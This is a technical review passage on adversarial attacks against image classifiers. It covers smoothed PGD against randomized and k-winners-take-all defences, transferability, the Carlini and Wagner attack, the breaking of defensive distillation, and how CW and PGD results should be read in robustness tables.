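For Learn2Perturb, a hundred ordinary steps left 20.5% accuracy, while ten smoothed steps left 47.2% despite computing more gradients, whichever figure is right. Someone who had used all the computation for smoothing would have reported more than twice the robust accuracy. The short attack wasn't limited by distance, since ten steps of 0.01 can carry a pixel across the allowed range and most of the way back. More likely, it had too few steps to correct its direction. A hundred steps also average out some of the model's noise, as Gao and colleagues had found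 for other random defences.

Against k-winners-take-all, by contrast, the smoothed attack was stronger. Ten smoothed steps, which took 160 gradients, left accuracy at 33.1%, while 100 ordinary steps left it at 48.2%. The smoothed attack used 60 more gradients, but that difference is too small to explain the result. Going from 10 to 100 ordinary steps lowered accuracy by 9.8 points. Even at that rate, another 60 steps would lower it by only about 6.5 more, leaving it above 41%.

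The same nearly matched comparison is possible for both deterministic defences in all four settings:

| Setting | Anti-Adversaries, PGD 100 | Anti-Adversaries, smoothed 10 | k-winners, PGD 100 | k-winners, smoothed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.6% | 43.9% | 48.2% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-100, smaller network | 43.6% | 29.6% | 37.5% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-100, larger network | 62.4% | 59.2% | 51.3% | 46.1% |
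| Imagenette | 57.1% | 44.8% | 52.0% | 33.6% |

Smoothing makes the attack stronger in seven of the eight comparisons and weaker by 0.3 points in the other. These results are better evidence for smoothing than the 48 comparisons with equal numbers of steps. For the random defences, ten smoothed steps beat a hundred ordinary ones in only 10 of 16 cases, even though they use more gradients.

Running the smoothed attack on k-winners-take-all for longer, with 1,600 gradients instead of 160, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only another 2.4 points. This study didn't test whether 16 noisy copies per step is a good way to use 1,600 gradients, because it didn't run alternatives such as 1,600 ordinary steps or 1,600 steps with one noisy copy each.

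Anti-Adversaries also has a weakness that makes smoothing unnecessary. Eustratiadis and colleagues explain in a workshop version of the study that its extra layer shifts each input to make the network more confident in whatever it already predicts. That makes correctly classified images harder to attack, but an image that fools the bare network still fools the defended one. An attacker with full access can therefore remove the layer, run PGD on the bare network, and submit the resulting images to the defended one. If the bare network was trained normally, PGD should reduce its accuracy to almost zero, whereas the strongest smoothed attack in the table leaves 25.9%.

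### Input noise and model noise together

Eustratiadis and colleagues argue that smoothing and EOT solve different problems. EOT gives a better estimate of the gradient at the current image but no information about the gradient nearby. To test this they crossed the two in a ten-step attack on CIFAR-10:

| Averaging | Gradients per step | Parametric noise injection | Learn2Perturb | SE-SNN | WCA |
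|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 50.6% | 58.9% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
| EOT only | 16 | 49.1% | 54.4% | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| Input noise only | 16 | 48.7% | 55.0% | 39.7% | 61.1% |
| Both | 256 | 34.8% | 47.2% | 21.3% | 53.3% |

Against parametric noise injection, each kind of averaging gains the attack less than two points alone, but the two together gain 15.8. The combination also gains more than the sum of the separate effects against Learn2Perturb and SE-SNN, but not against WCA, where the separate effects add up to 24.5 points and the combination gains 18.7.

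The combined attack computed 16 times as many gradients as either of the others, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit came from mixing two kinds of noise and how much from the larger sample. Eustratiadis and colleagues tried up to 32 samples of each kind alone and found that neither matched the combination, but 32 is still far fewer than the 256 used in the combined attack.

A short calculation suggests that the nested average is not even the best use of 256 gradients. For one pixel, let $\tau_{in}^2$ be the variance in the gradient that comes from where the noisy copy lands, and $\tau_{mod}^2$ the variance that comes from the model's noise. If the model makes n fresh draws for each of m copies, the average has variance

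$$\frac{\tau_{in}^2}{m} + \frac{\tau_{mod}^2}{mn}$$

With m = n = 16, this is $\tau_{in}^2/16 + \tau_{mod}^2/256$. With 256 noisy copies and one draw per copy, it is $(\tau_{in}^2 + \tau_{mod}^2)/256$, which is lower for the same number of gradients. On this account, averaging over noisy copies also averages over the model's noise, so an attacker who wants a better estimate should add copies rather than draws per copy.

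This explanation holds only if each copy gets a fresh draw of noisy weights. A program that runs all the copies through the network as one batch may use a single draw for the whole batch, and then adding copies doesn't reduce the effect of the model's noise. That would explain why input noise alone did so little against parametric noise injection, but the paper doesn't specify whether the copies shared a draw.

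The ablation also used only ten steps, so errors had little chance to cancel between steps. Against parametric noise injection, ordinary PGD reached 31.4% in a hundred steps, lower than the 34.8% that each kind of averaging reached in ten steps.

### Why does it work on a network full of jumps?

The k-winners-take-all result is puzzling because averaged gradients miss jumps in the loss entirely, and this network's loss is full of them. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, designed the network so that the discontinuities would be dense and the gradient useless to an attacker.

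*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* first tested the defence with 400 steps of ordinary PGD, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated without rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. The paper then plotted the margin along a random direction, over changes of up to 0.1% of the pixel range. The margin repeatedly stayed roughly level and then flipped to a new value. A gradient computed on one of these plateaus is accurate there but doesn't help the attacker predict the next flip.

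*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* addresses this by estimating the slope over a wider region, using Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 and up to 20,000 noisy copies per step. After 100 steps, the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of the network fell to 0.16%, from 50.0% in the original evaluation, and that of an ordinary version fell from 13.1% to 0%. The paper's text describes finite differences, which compare loss values and so pick up jumps, but its formula averages gradients, which miss them. The result therefore doesn't show which kind of estimate the attack needs.

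Two other studies, one of them by Eustratiadis and colleagues, did average gradients, and the attack still worked. The other, *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), introduced a set of automatic checks for broken attacks. Pintor and colleagues averaged gradients across 2,000 noisy copies, fixed a fault in the attack's code and ran more steps. Together these changes lowered accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images from 67% to 9%. Auto-PGD without noise had left accuracy at 35% with cross-entropy and 28% with the DLR loss.

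So the slopes on the plateaus must carry some information about the broader trend. A plausible reason is that all the plateaus use the same weights. Crossing a boundary switches some units on and others off, but units that stay on contribute to the gradient on both sides. Each plateau's gradient would then be the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that plateau, and averaging the gradients from many plateaus would leave mostly the shared part. Suppose the specific part is ten times as long as the shared part and unrelated from one plateau to the next. One gradient then has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the shared direction, an average of 16 has 0.37, and an average of 2,000 has 0.98.

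The published attacks fit this picture, though loosely:

| Attack on k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | Copies per step | σ | Before smoothing | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eustratiadis and colleagues, 10 steps | 16 | 0.05 | 58.0% | 33.1% |
| Eustratiadis and colleagues, 100 steps | 16 | 0.05 | 48.2% | 30.7% |
| Pintor and colleagues | 2,000 | 0.031 | 67% | 9% |
| *On Adaptive Attacks*, 100 steps | up to 20,000 | 0.031 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

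The networks, noise scales and starting evaluations all differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of m. It does make 16 copies look far too few for this defence, and Eustratiadis and colleagues chose that number by testing only the random ones.

Some of the improvement is possible without smoothing, by keeping adversarial points the search has already found. Pintor and colleagues found that several widely used PGD programs return the last point of the search even if only an earlier point was adversarial. This happens often when the loss is rough. In the original attack on k-winners-take-all, it affected 23% of the images, so keeping the earlier adversarial points would have lowered accuracy under attack from 67% to about 44%. WT-PGD as printed also returns its last point. If the experiments did the same, some of its advantage over PGD may come from smoothed searches being less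 likely to leave an adversarial example after finding it.

SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for a software library of attacks, shows both effects in a small demonstration. It runs 100-step PGD against a k-winners-take-all network on five images. Returning the last point fools the network on none of them. Keeping the best point instead fools it on two, and adding an average over 300 noisy samples per step raises this to four. Half of the successes therefore came from keeping the best point, though five images are too few to generalize from.

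Pintor and colleagues call the averaging "EoT", as does SecML-Torch, although the k-winners-take-all network is deterministic and the attack adds all the noise. A robustness result labelled "PGD with EOT" can therefore involve averaging over the model's randomness, over nearby inputs, or over both. Anyone trying to reproduce the result needs to know which, because a deterministic model gives the same gradient every time it is run on the same input.

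### Transfer between ordinary networks

Smoothing is hardly needed to attack an undefended network, because plain PGD already defeats it. But adversarial examples computed from that network's gradients can still transfer poorly to other networks. In a 2018 study, Wu and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one ImageNet network and tried them on another, using an l_∞ budget of 15/255 and 5,000 images that all the networks classified correctly.

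In their comparison, examples made on DenseNet-121 succeeded against ResNet-152 50.1% of the time with 100 ordinary steps and 80.6% with 5 smoothed ones. Smoothing helped in all 20 pairs of networks they tried, by between 4.1 and 33.1 percentage points. It helped least between two networks from the VGG family, where the ordinary attack already succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The smoothed attack differs from its rival in two ways, since it adds noise and takes fewer, larger steps. A long attack might transfer badly because it overfits to the source network. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this in targeted attacks, where extra small steps made transfer worse. Their other experiments make it an unlikely explanation here:

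| Source and target | 5 plain steps | 100 plain steps | 1 smoothed step | 5 smoothed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients per image | 5 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 | – | 50.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 58.7% | 62.2% | 72.5% | 82.2% |
| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 15.9% | 24.1% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| VGG-13 to VGG-19 | – | 90.6% | 84.6% | 96.4% |

In the two pairs where both figures exist, 5 plain steps transfer worse than 100, so the improvement didn't come from taking fewer steps. A single smoothed step with 20 noisy copies beat 100 plain steps in 18 of the 20 pairs, using a fifth as many gradients. The exceptions were again the two VGG networks.

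Wu and colleagues found that averaging the gradient over more noisy copies of the input brought the source network's gradient closer to the target's, both within one family (VGG-13 to VGG-16) and across families (DenseNet-121 to VGG-13). It also raised the success rate of a one-step attack at every budget they tried.

For one picture of a lamp, ResNet-34's gradient was split into a component along its smoothed gradient, estimated from 1,000 noisy copies of the picture, and a remainder. A small step in either direction changed ResNet-34's prediction. On DenseNet-121, a small step along the smoothed gradient also changed the prediction, but even a large step along the remainder did not. The remainder is a real weakness of ResNet-34 that DenseNet-121 doesn't share, so a white-box attack on ResNet-34 gains nothing by avoiding it.

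If this explanation is right, smoothing should help little when the two networks differ by more than ripples. The CIFAR-10 results fit this prediction. Between two accurate networks, ResNet-20 and DenseNet, smoothing raised the attack's success rate from 85.9% to 97.6%. When the source was LeNet, a small, old design with a test accuracy of 76.9%, smoothing raised the success rate against ResNet-20 only from 30.8% to 31.7%.

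Smoothing also combined well with other ways of improving transfer, such as attacking several source networks at once or adding momentum. For transfer from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, the success rate was 68.7% with momentum, 80.3% with smoothing, and 86.7% with both. This is not a fair comparison of momentum and smoothing, because the momentum attack used only 5 gradients, against 100 for the smoothed attack. The smoothed examples also remained adversarial more often after rotation, blurring, added noise and JPEG compression, although the attack had averaged only over Gaussian noise.

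These networks all date from 2018 or earlier and had no defence, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well attacks transfer between current models. Later transfer attacks, such as variance tuning, use the same idea.

Eustratiadis and colleagues used variance tuning as a white-box attack on their six defences, with and without Gaussian smoothing. On CIFAR-10, variance tuning alone reduced accuracy more than ten-step PGD did on every defence. Learn2Perturb's accuracy, for example, was 31.7% under variance tuning and 56.1% under PGD. Adding Gaussian smoothing lowered accuracy by a further 8.0 to 20.9 points. Smoothing can still help because variance tuning, although it already samples the neighbourhood, includes gradients from single points in its updates, and a rough loss can distort these. Smoothed variance tuning was stronger than smoothed ten-step PGD on four of the six defences and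 weaker on SE-SNN and k-winners-take-all. It is unclear how many gradients each result required, so the results don't show which attack makes better use of computation.

### What if the loss is already smooth?

Adversarial training flattens the loss around the data, so smoothing should help less against adversarially trained models. If the gradient barely changes over the region that the noise covers, averaging gradients over 16 noisy copies gives almost the same direction as a single gradient but takes 16 times as much computation.

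Eustratiadis and colleagues plotted the losses of nine of the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defences on RobustBench at the time, as examples of smooth losses, but didn't run the smoothed attack on any of them. Their study therefore shows that smoothing helps against defences with rough losses, but not whether it helps against others.

Pintor and colleagues come closer to measuring this. One of their checks samples 100 points within an l_2 distance of 0.001 of an image and computes the average change in the loss, relative to its value at the image. If the change is 10% or more, they recommend averaging. The check was positive for all ten images they tried with k-winners-take-all. It was never positive for an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network that kept 48% accuracy under 100-step PGD, or any of six published defences with robustness claims.

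Passing this check rules out only very fine ripples in the loss. With σ = 0.05, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image typically lies 2.77 away from the original, nearly three thousand times the check's radius, so a loss could pass and still have wider ripples that Gaussian averaging would remove. A loss that passes may also be hard to climb. On each of the six published defences, Auto-PGD failed on between two and ten of ten images even with no limit on the perturbation, when it should have succeeded every time. Pintor and colleagues attribute this to poor local optima such as flat regions, and they suggest changing the loss function rather than averaging.

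Results from other attacks give a rough upper limit on how much smoothing could strengthen PGD. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered accuracy three percentage points further than the original PGD attack, and other attacks have barely improved on AutoAttack for networks of that kind. Unless smoothed PGD finds adversarial examples that every other attack has missed, it could gain at most about three points over ordinary PGD. Targeting each wrong class in turn already achieves most of that gain.

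## How does the Carlini and Wagner attack work?

The CW attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network choose a target class t:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_i Z_i(x+\delta) = t, \qquad 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1$$

Gradient methods can't work with the condition on the class directly. An image either meets it or doesn't, and a tiny change to an image that doesn't will almost never alter that, so there is no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a function f that is positive while the network prefers another class and zero or negative once it chooses t. They multiply f by a constant c and add it to the squared distance:

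$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

Szegedy and colleagues had already used a penalty of this kind in 2013, with cross-entropy as the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the loss as the only difference between the two formulations, although the attacks also use different optimisers.

### What the constant c does

A linear classifier with two classes shows how c affects the result. Suppose the margin at x is 1 and its gradient has length 2. Moving a distance r straight towards the boundary reduces the margin to 1 − 2r, so the boundary is at r = 0.5. If f is the margin, cut off at zero, the objective is

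$$r^2 + c\,\max(1-2r,\,0)$$

Before the boundary, its slope is 2r − 2c. The objective therefore falls until r = c, unless the search reaches the boundary first.

| c | Best distance r | Margin there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 |

When c is below 0.5, the search stops before reaching the boundary and the attack fails. At 0.5 or above, it ends on the boundary, and a larger c doesn't move it farther because the penalty is zero there.

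This depends on the penalty's sharp corner at zero. If we squared the penalty, the best distance would be 2c/(1 + 4c), which approaches 0.5 but never reaches it. The same problem can arise with the unsquared penalty if a network's margin flattens out as it reaches zero. So Carlini and Wagner's statement that some c makes the two problems equivalent does not hold for every possible network.

On a real network, c can also be too large. The first steps then follow whichever direction reduces f fastest, regardless of the distance, which can lead to a poor solution. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. They recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In 70% of cases, this gave a distance within 5% of the distance from the best c, and in 98% of cases, within 30%.

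### The full l_2 attack

The attack optimises a new variable w, with one entry for each pixel value, and computes the image from it:

$$\min_w \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\, f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac12\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The function f is the CW loss. With κ = 0, it is the amount by which the target's logit is below the largest other logit, or zero if the target's logit is the largest. For logits of 2, 1 and −1 with the second class as the target, f is 1. If the logits change to 1.2, 1.5 and −1, the target's logit is the largest and f is 0. For an untargeted attack, the margin replaces the logit difference. PGD can also use the CW loss instead of cross-entropy.

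The confidence parameter κ makes the attack continue past the decision boundary. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 above the next-highest logit, which makes the target at least 148 times as probable as any other class. In the linear example, κ = 1 moves the stopping point from 0.5 to 1 and doubles the smallest c that is sufficient.

Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when they want the smallest perturbation and raise it when they want adversarial examples that transfer to other networks. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and attacked one. The share of examples that also fooled the other rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. A suitable κ depends on the network, because some networks have much larger logits than others.

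The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so x′ is always between 0 and 1 and the optimiser needs no other limits. But the slope of x′ with respect to w is 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. Because w would be infinite for a black or white pixel, the code shrinks the range slightly before converting the image, which makes the slope at a black pixel about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

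Plain gradient descent would barely move such a pixel at an ordinary learning rate. Adam can still move it because it rescales each pixel's step. That may be one reason Adam found adversarial examples much faster than gradient descent with or without momentum. Carlini and Wagner report that all three optimizers eventually found equally good ones.

The search over c runs outside this optimisation. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, implements it as follows:

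1. Set c to 0.001.
2. Starting from the original image, take up to 10,000 Adam steps with a learning rate of 0.01.
3. After every step, check the predicted class and save the image if it is the closest success so far.
4. If the round failed and no earlier round succeeded, multiply c by ten. Otherwise, set c halfway between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked.
5. After nine rounds, return the closest success from any of them.

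In the linear example, c takes the values 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.4375, 0.494 and 0.522. The nine rounds therefore place the threshold of 0.5 between the last two.

Nine full rounds require 90,000 gradient computations per image. Carlini and Wagner considered this acceptable for an attacker, since none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image. The computation is a bigger problem for defenders who want to train on the adversarial images, and *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls the attack impractical for that purpose.

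Carlini and Wagner also describe running the search from several starting points, drawn at random from a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from that image to the closest adversarial example found so far. The code in *l2_attack.py* instead starts every round at the original image, so two evaluations that both used "the CW attack" may have used different starting points.

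### The l_∞ and l_0 versions

Replacing the squared l_2 distance with the l_∞ norm doesn't work well, because that norm depends only on the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. Minimizing the norm reduces only the first change, while minimizing f increases both. If the f term adds 0.01 to each and the norm term subtracts 0.02 from the larger, the changes become 0.49 and 0.50. The next step reverses them, and the search alternates between these two points indefinitely.

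Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ:

$$\min_\delta \; c\, f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\, 0)$$

The printed formula omits the absolute value, which is needed to limit negative changes. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. On CIFAR-10, the average result for a random target class was 0.013, which takes about 40 reductions to reach.

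Carlini and Wagner write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to reach any chosen class on ImageNet. Their averages support this only for untargeted attacks, which needed a change of 0.004, or one pixel level. The average change was 0.006 for random target classes and 0.01 for the least likely class.

The l_0 version minimises the number of pixels that change. This number has no useful gradient, since a pixel counts the same whether it changes a little or a lot. The attack therefore starts with a successful l_2 perturbation and removes pixels from it. For each pixel, it multiplies the change by the gradient of f to estimate how much that pixel contributes to the misclassification. It then takes the pixel with the smallest contribution, fixes it at its original value, and runs the l_2 attack again on the rest. When the l_2 attack can no longer succeed, the l_0 attack returns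 the last successful perturbation. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change, ignoring the gradient, resulted in 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

Freezing one pixel at a time is slow, so *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) freezes several per round, up to about six when 400 pixels have changed. Each round starts from the previous solution, and c doubles whenever the l_2 attack fails. For random target classes, the l_0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. The older Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which adds pixels instead of removing them, needed at least 45 on MNIST and 58 on CIFAR-10.

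### Seven objectives and three ways to keep pixels valid

Carlini and Wagner chose the CW loss and the tanh variable after testing alternatives on MNIST. They tried seven versions of f, each with three ways of handling the pixel range, on 1,000 random cases. Every attack ran 20 rounds of search over c, with 10,000 Adam steps per round.

One alternative to tanh clips the image to the valid range after each step. Carlini and Wagner call this "projected gradient descent", but it isn't PGD in the usual sense because it has no budget ε. They expected it to work poorly with momentum and similar methods, because clipping changes the image between updates. The other alternative leaves the variables unclipped and clips only the image that goes into f. A pixel value can then drift to, say, 1.3. Reducing it to 1.2 doesn't change the clipped image, so the gradient of f doesn't push it back towards the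 valid range.

The table gives the mean distance for random target classes. If an attack sometimes failed, the mean covers only its successes, and its success rate follows in brackets.

| Penalty f | tanh | Clip inside f | Clip after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| Difference of probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| The same, smoothed at zero | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
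| Target's probability, shortfall from 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Shifted logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
| Difference of logits (CW loss) | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| The same, smoothed at zero | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

The attack in the second row failed on more than half the cases, presumably the harder ones, so its 3.22 isn't the best result. Cross-entropy was the worst of the four losses that always succeeded, though Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of all seven. With tanh, its mean distance was 25% larger than the CW loss's.

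For the CW loss, clipping after each step did about as well as using tanh, with means of 3.41 and 3.47. The tanh variable is the attack's most recognisable feature, but evidently not the source of its strength. Clipping inside f did worse, with a mean of 4.11.

When Carlini and Wagner later compare their l_2 attack with older ones on MNIST, they report a mean distance of 1.76 for random targets, about half the figure in this test. The difference would roughly make sense if the table here lists squared distances. In that case, cross-entropy's disadvantage in actual distance is closer to 12%.

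### Why does cross-entropy do worse?

Carlini and Wagner argue that one value of c has to balance the two terms throughout the search, so the slope of f should stay about the same from the original image to the boundary. They found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line between an image and its adversarial example, which gives a penalty based on logits a fairly steady slope. The target's probability instead follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the original image and steep at the boundary.

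The effect is large if the network is confident. If the linear classifier has a margin of 14 instead of 1, the boundary is at a distance of 7, and c = 7 is enough to reach it with the CW loss. If the attack instead tries to raise the cross-entropy of the true class, the slope of its loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ at the start and 0.5 at the boundary. With a small c, the search stops almost where it began. Moving past that point requires a c of about 221,000, which makes the gradient of the loss term at the boundary about 16,000 times as large as that of the distance term. A linear classifier has only one direction to follow, but on a real network, distance would have almost no influence on such a search.

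This explanation doesn't fit the cross-entropy of the target class, which a targeted attack would normally lower. The slope of that loss is proportional to one minus the target's probability, and in the same example that factor only falls from about 1 to 0.5. The printed formula uses the target class, but its sign would push the image away from that class, so it is unclear which version the experiment used.

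A milder drawback of lowering the target's cross-entropy is that the loss keeps falling after the attack has succeeded. In the original example, with a margin of 1, the optimum is on the boundary only when c = 1. The optimal distance is 0.75 for c = 2 and 1.41 for c = 10, whereas the CW loss gives 0.5 for all three values of c. A fine enough search over c could still find the right value.

### Breaking defensive distillation

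The attack became well known for defeating defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The defence trains two networks of the same design. While the first network trains, the softmax divides its logits by a constant T, called the temperature. A high temperature makes the output probabilities more even. The second network learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, then classifies new images with T set back to 1.

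Papernot and colleagues tested this with JSMA, stopping each attack once it had changed 112 pixel values. Distillation at T = 100 lowered JSMA's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then tried FGSM on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, and distillation lowered its success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

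Distillation shrank the network's gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰, which Papernot and colleagues took as evidence that it made the network smoother. On CIFAR-10, the distilled network's average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave a less favourable explanation. A network trained with its logits divided by a temperature T of 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. On MNIST, the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When T is set back to 1, the gradients vanish, even if the decision boundary is no farther away. Gradients also vanished in a CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein later tested.

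To test this, Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to JSMA. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, changing 45 pixels on average, so the distilled network was no harder to attack.

The CW attack doesn't require the temperature as an input. Multiplying the logits in the linear example by 100 gives a margin of 100 and a gradient of length 200. The boundary stays at 0.5, and the smallest sufficient c falls from 0.5 to 0.005, which the search over c can find. This only works if the attack receives the logits. Carlini (2016), in *nn robust attacks*, therefore tells users to supply a model without its softmax, and the l_0 code stops with an error if the outputs look like probabilities.

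All three versions of the attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks. This 100% is not directly comparable to the earlier 0.5%, because the earlier tests limited the number of changed pixels, while Carlini and Wagner counted a success at any distance. An attack with no distance limit should always succeed, so the distances are better evidence of whether distillation works. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the mean distance to an adversarial example.

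They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network transferred to a distilled one, and the success rate reached 100% at κ = 40, twice the value needed for transfer between two ordinary networks.

Defeating defensive distillation may not have required such an elaborate attack. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler targeted attacks, including a targeted gradient-sign method, also get past it. The slopes above suggest why. On a very confident network, the cross-entropy of a target class still has a large gradient, provided the code computes the logarithm without first rounding the probability to zero.

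Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and attributed this to gradient masking. They proposed a version that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an extra class for inputs on which the first network is uncertain. On MNIST, this version either recovered the correct class or flagged the input for many small perturbations, but it lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. An attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's could still evade it when κ was between 2 and 2.5.

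## How do projected gradient descent and the Carlini and Wagner attack compare?

PGD and the CW attack differ in the question they answer, the loss they use and the way they search. When one of them does better in an experiment, any of these could be the reason. The choices are also independent of each other, because researchers have combined them in other ways:

| Attack | Question | Loss | Search |
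|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Highest loss within a budget | Cross-entropy | Signed or normalised steps, projected into the ball |
| PGD with the CW loss | Highest loss within a budget | Logit difference | The same |
| CW attack | Smallest successful perturbation | Logit difference | Adam, repeated for several values of c |
| Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) | Smallest successful perturbation | Cross-entropy | Normalised steps, projected onto a ball whose radius changes |

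DDN, a faster successor to the CW attack, answers the CW attack's question with PGD's usual loss and something close to PGD's steps.

### One budget or every budget?

One set of CW runs gives the whole curve of robust accuracy as a function of ε, though only for the norm that the attack minimised. A PGD run gives one point on the curve, so Mądry and colleagues had to rerun the attack at every value of ε to draw curves for their networks.

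We can also use a fixed-budget attack to estimate the smallest successful perturbation by searching over ε. In their AttackBench experiments, Cinà and colleagues started l_∞ attacks at ε = 1/255, then doubled ε after each failure or halved it after each success until they had one value that failed and one that succeeded. They then repeatedly tried the midpoint. Suppose an image's smallest successful perturbation is 3/255. The attack fails at 1/255 and 2/255 and succeeds at 4/255, and seven more runs narrow the range to a sixty-fourth of a pixel level. But the ten runs share a fixed amount of computation, so an attack that could have taken 1,000 steps at a single ε gets only 100 at each.

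PGD can also succeed at a budget of 4/255 and then fail in a separate run at 5/255, even though the perturbation it found at 4/255 is still allowed. An evaluator who reruns PGD at several budgets should therefore count a success at one budget as a success at every larger one.

PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as it runs, so it often ends well past the decision boundary, while the CW attack with κ = 0 ends almost exactly on it. Rounding the CW attack's pixel values to integers can therefore restore the correct class. Carlini and Wagner repaired such images by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed, and they counted only images that still fooled the classifier after rounding.

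The size of the perturbation an attack needs can still separate two models when a fixed budget is too large to do so. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked image classifiers with between 1 and 12 attention layers. At an l_∞ budget of 1/255, PGD succeeded less often against the deeper versions of one design. At 4/255 it succeeded so often that depth made little difference. The CW attack under l_2 still needed larger perturbations against the deeper models. The two attacks differed in norm as well as in what was measured, so this isn't a clean comparison of them.

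### What does "CW" mean in a results table?

In many papers, "CW" refers to PGD with the CW loss, not to the attack that Carlini and Wagner designed. Mądry and colleagues used the name this way in 2017:

| Network and budget | PGD with cross-entropy | PGD with the CW loss ("CW") |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 93.2% (40 steps) | 94.0% (40 steps) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 45.8% (20 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

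PGD was slightly weaker with the CW loss on both networks, even with ten extra steps on CIFAR-10. Raising κ to 50 barely strengthened the attack on MNIST, where robust accuracy was 93.9%. These figures compare two losses inside the same search, so they don't show whether the original CW attack is weaker than PGD.

The gap between the two losses was larger when Mądry and colleagues computed the examples on a separately trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network and then tested them on the target network. The target's accuracy was 64.2% against 7 steps with cross-entropy and 78.7% against 30 steps with the CW loss. If κ was zero, this is probably because an attack with the CW loss stops changing an example once the copy misclassifies it. Such examples barely fool the copy and are less likely to fool another network. The number of steps also differed, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

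*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) also reports robust accuracy under "PGD-20" and "CW-20", both with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. The original CW attack has no budget, so CW-20 is almost certainly PGD with the CW loss. On all 28 networks trained against multi-step attacks, robust accuracy was 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points lower under CW-20 than under PGD-20.

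The choice of loss changed which network looked more robust. The table compares two networks with the same large architecture, one trained with ordinary PGD and the other with MART, a variant that gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong.

| Dataset | Training | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 46.54% | 44.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 46.83% | 42.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 24.04% | 22.00% |
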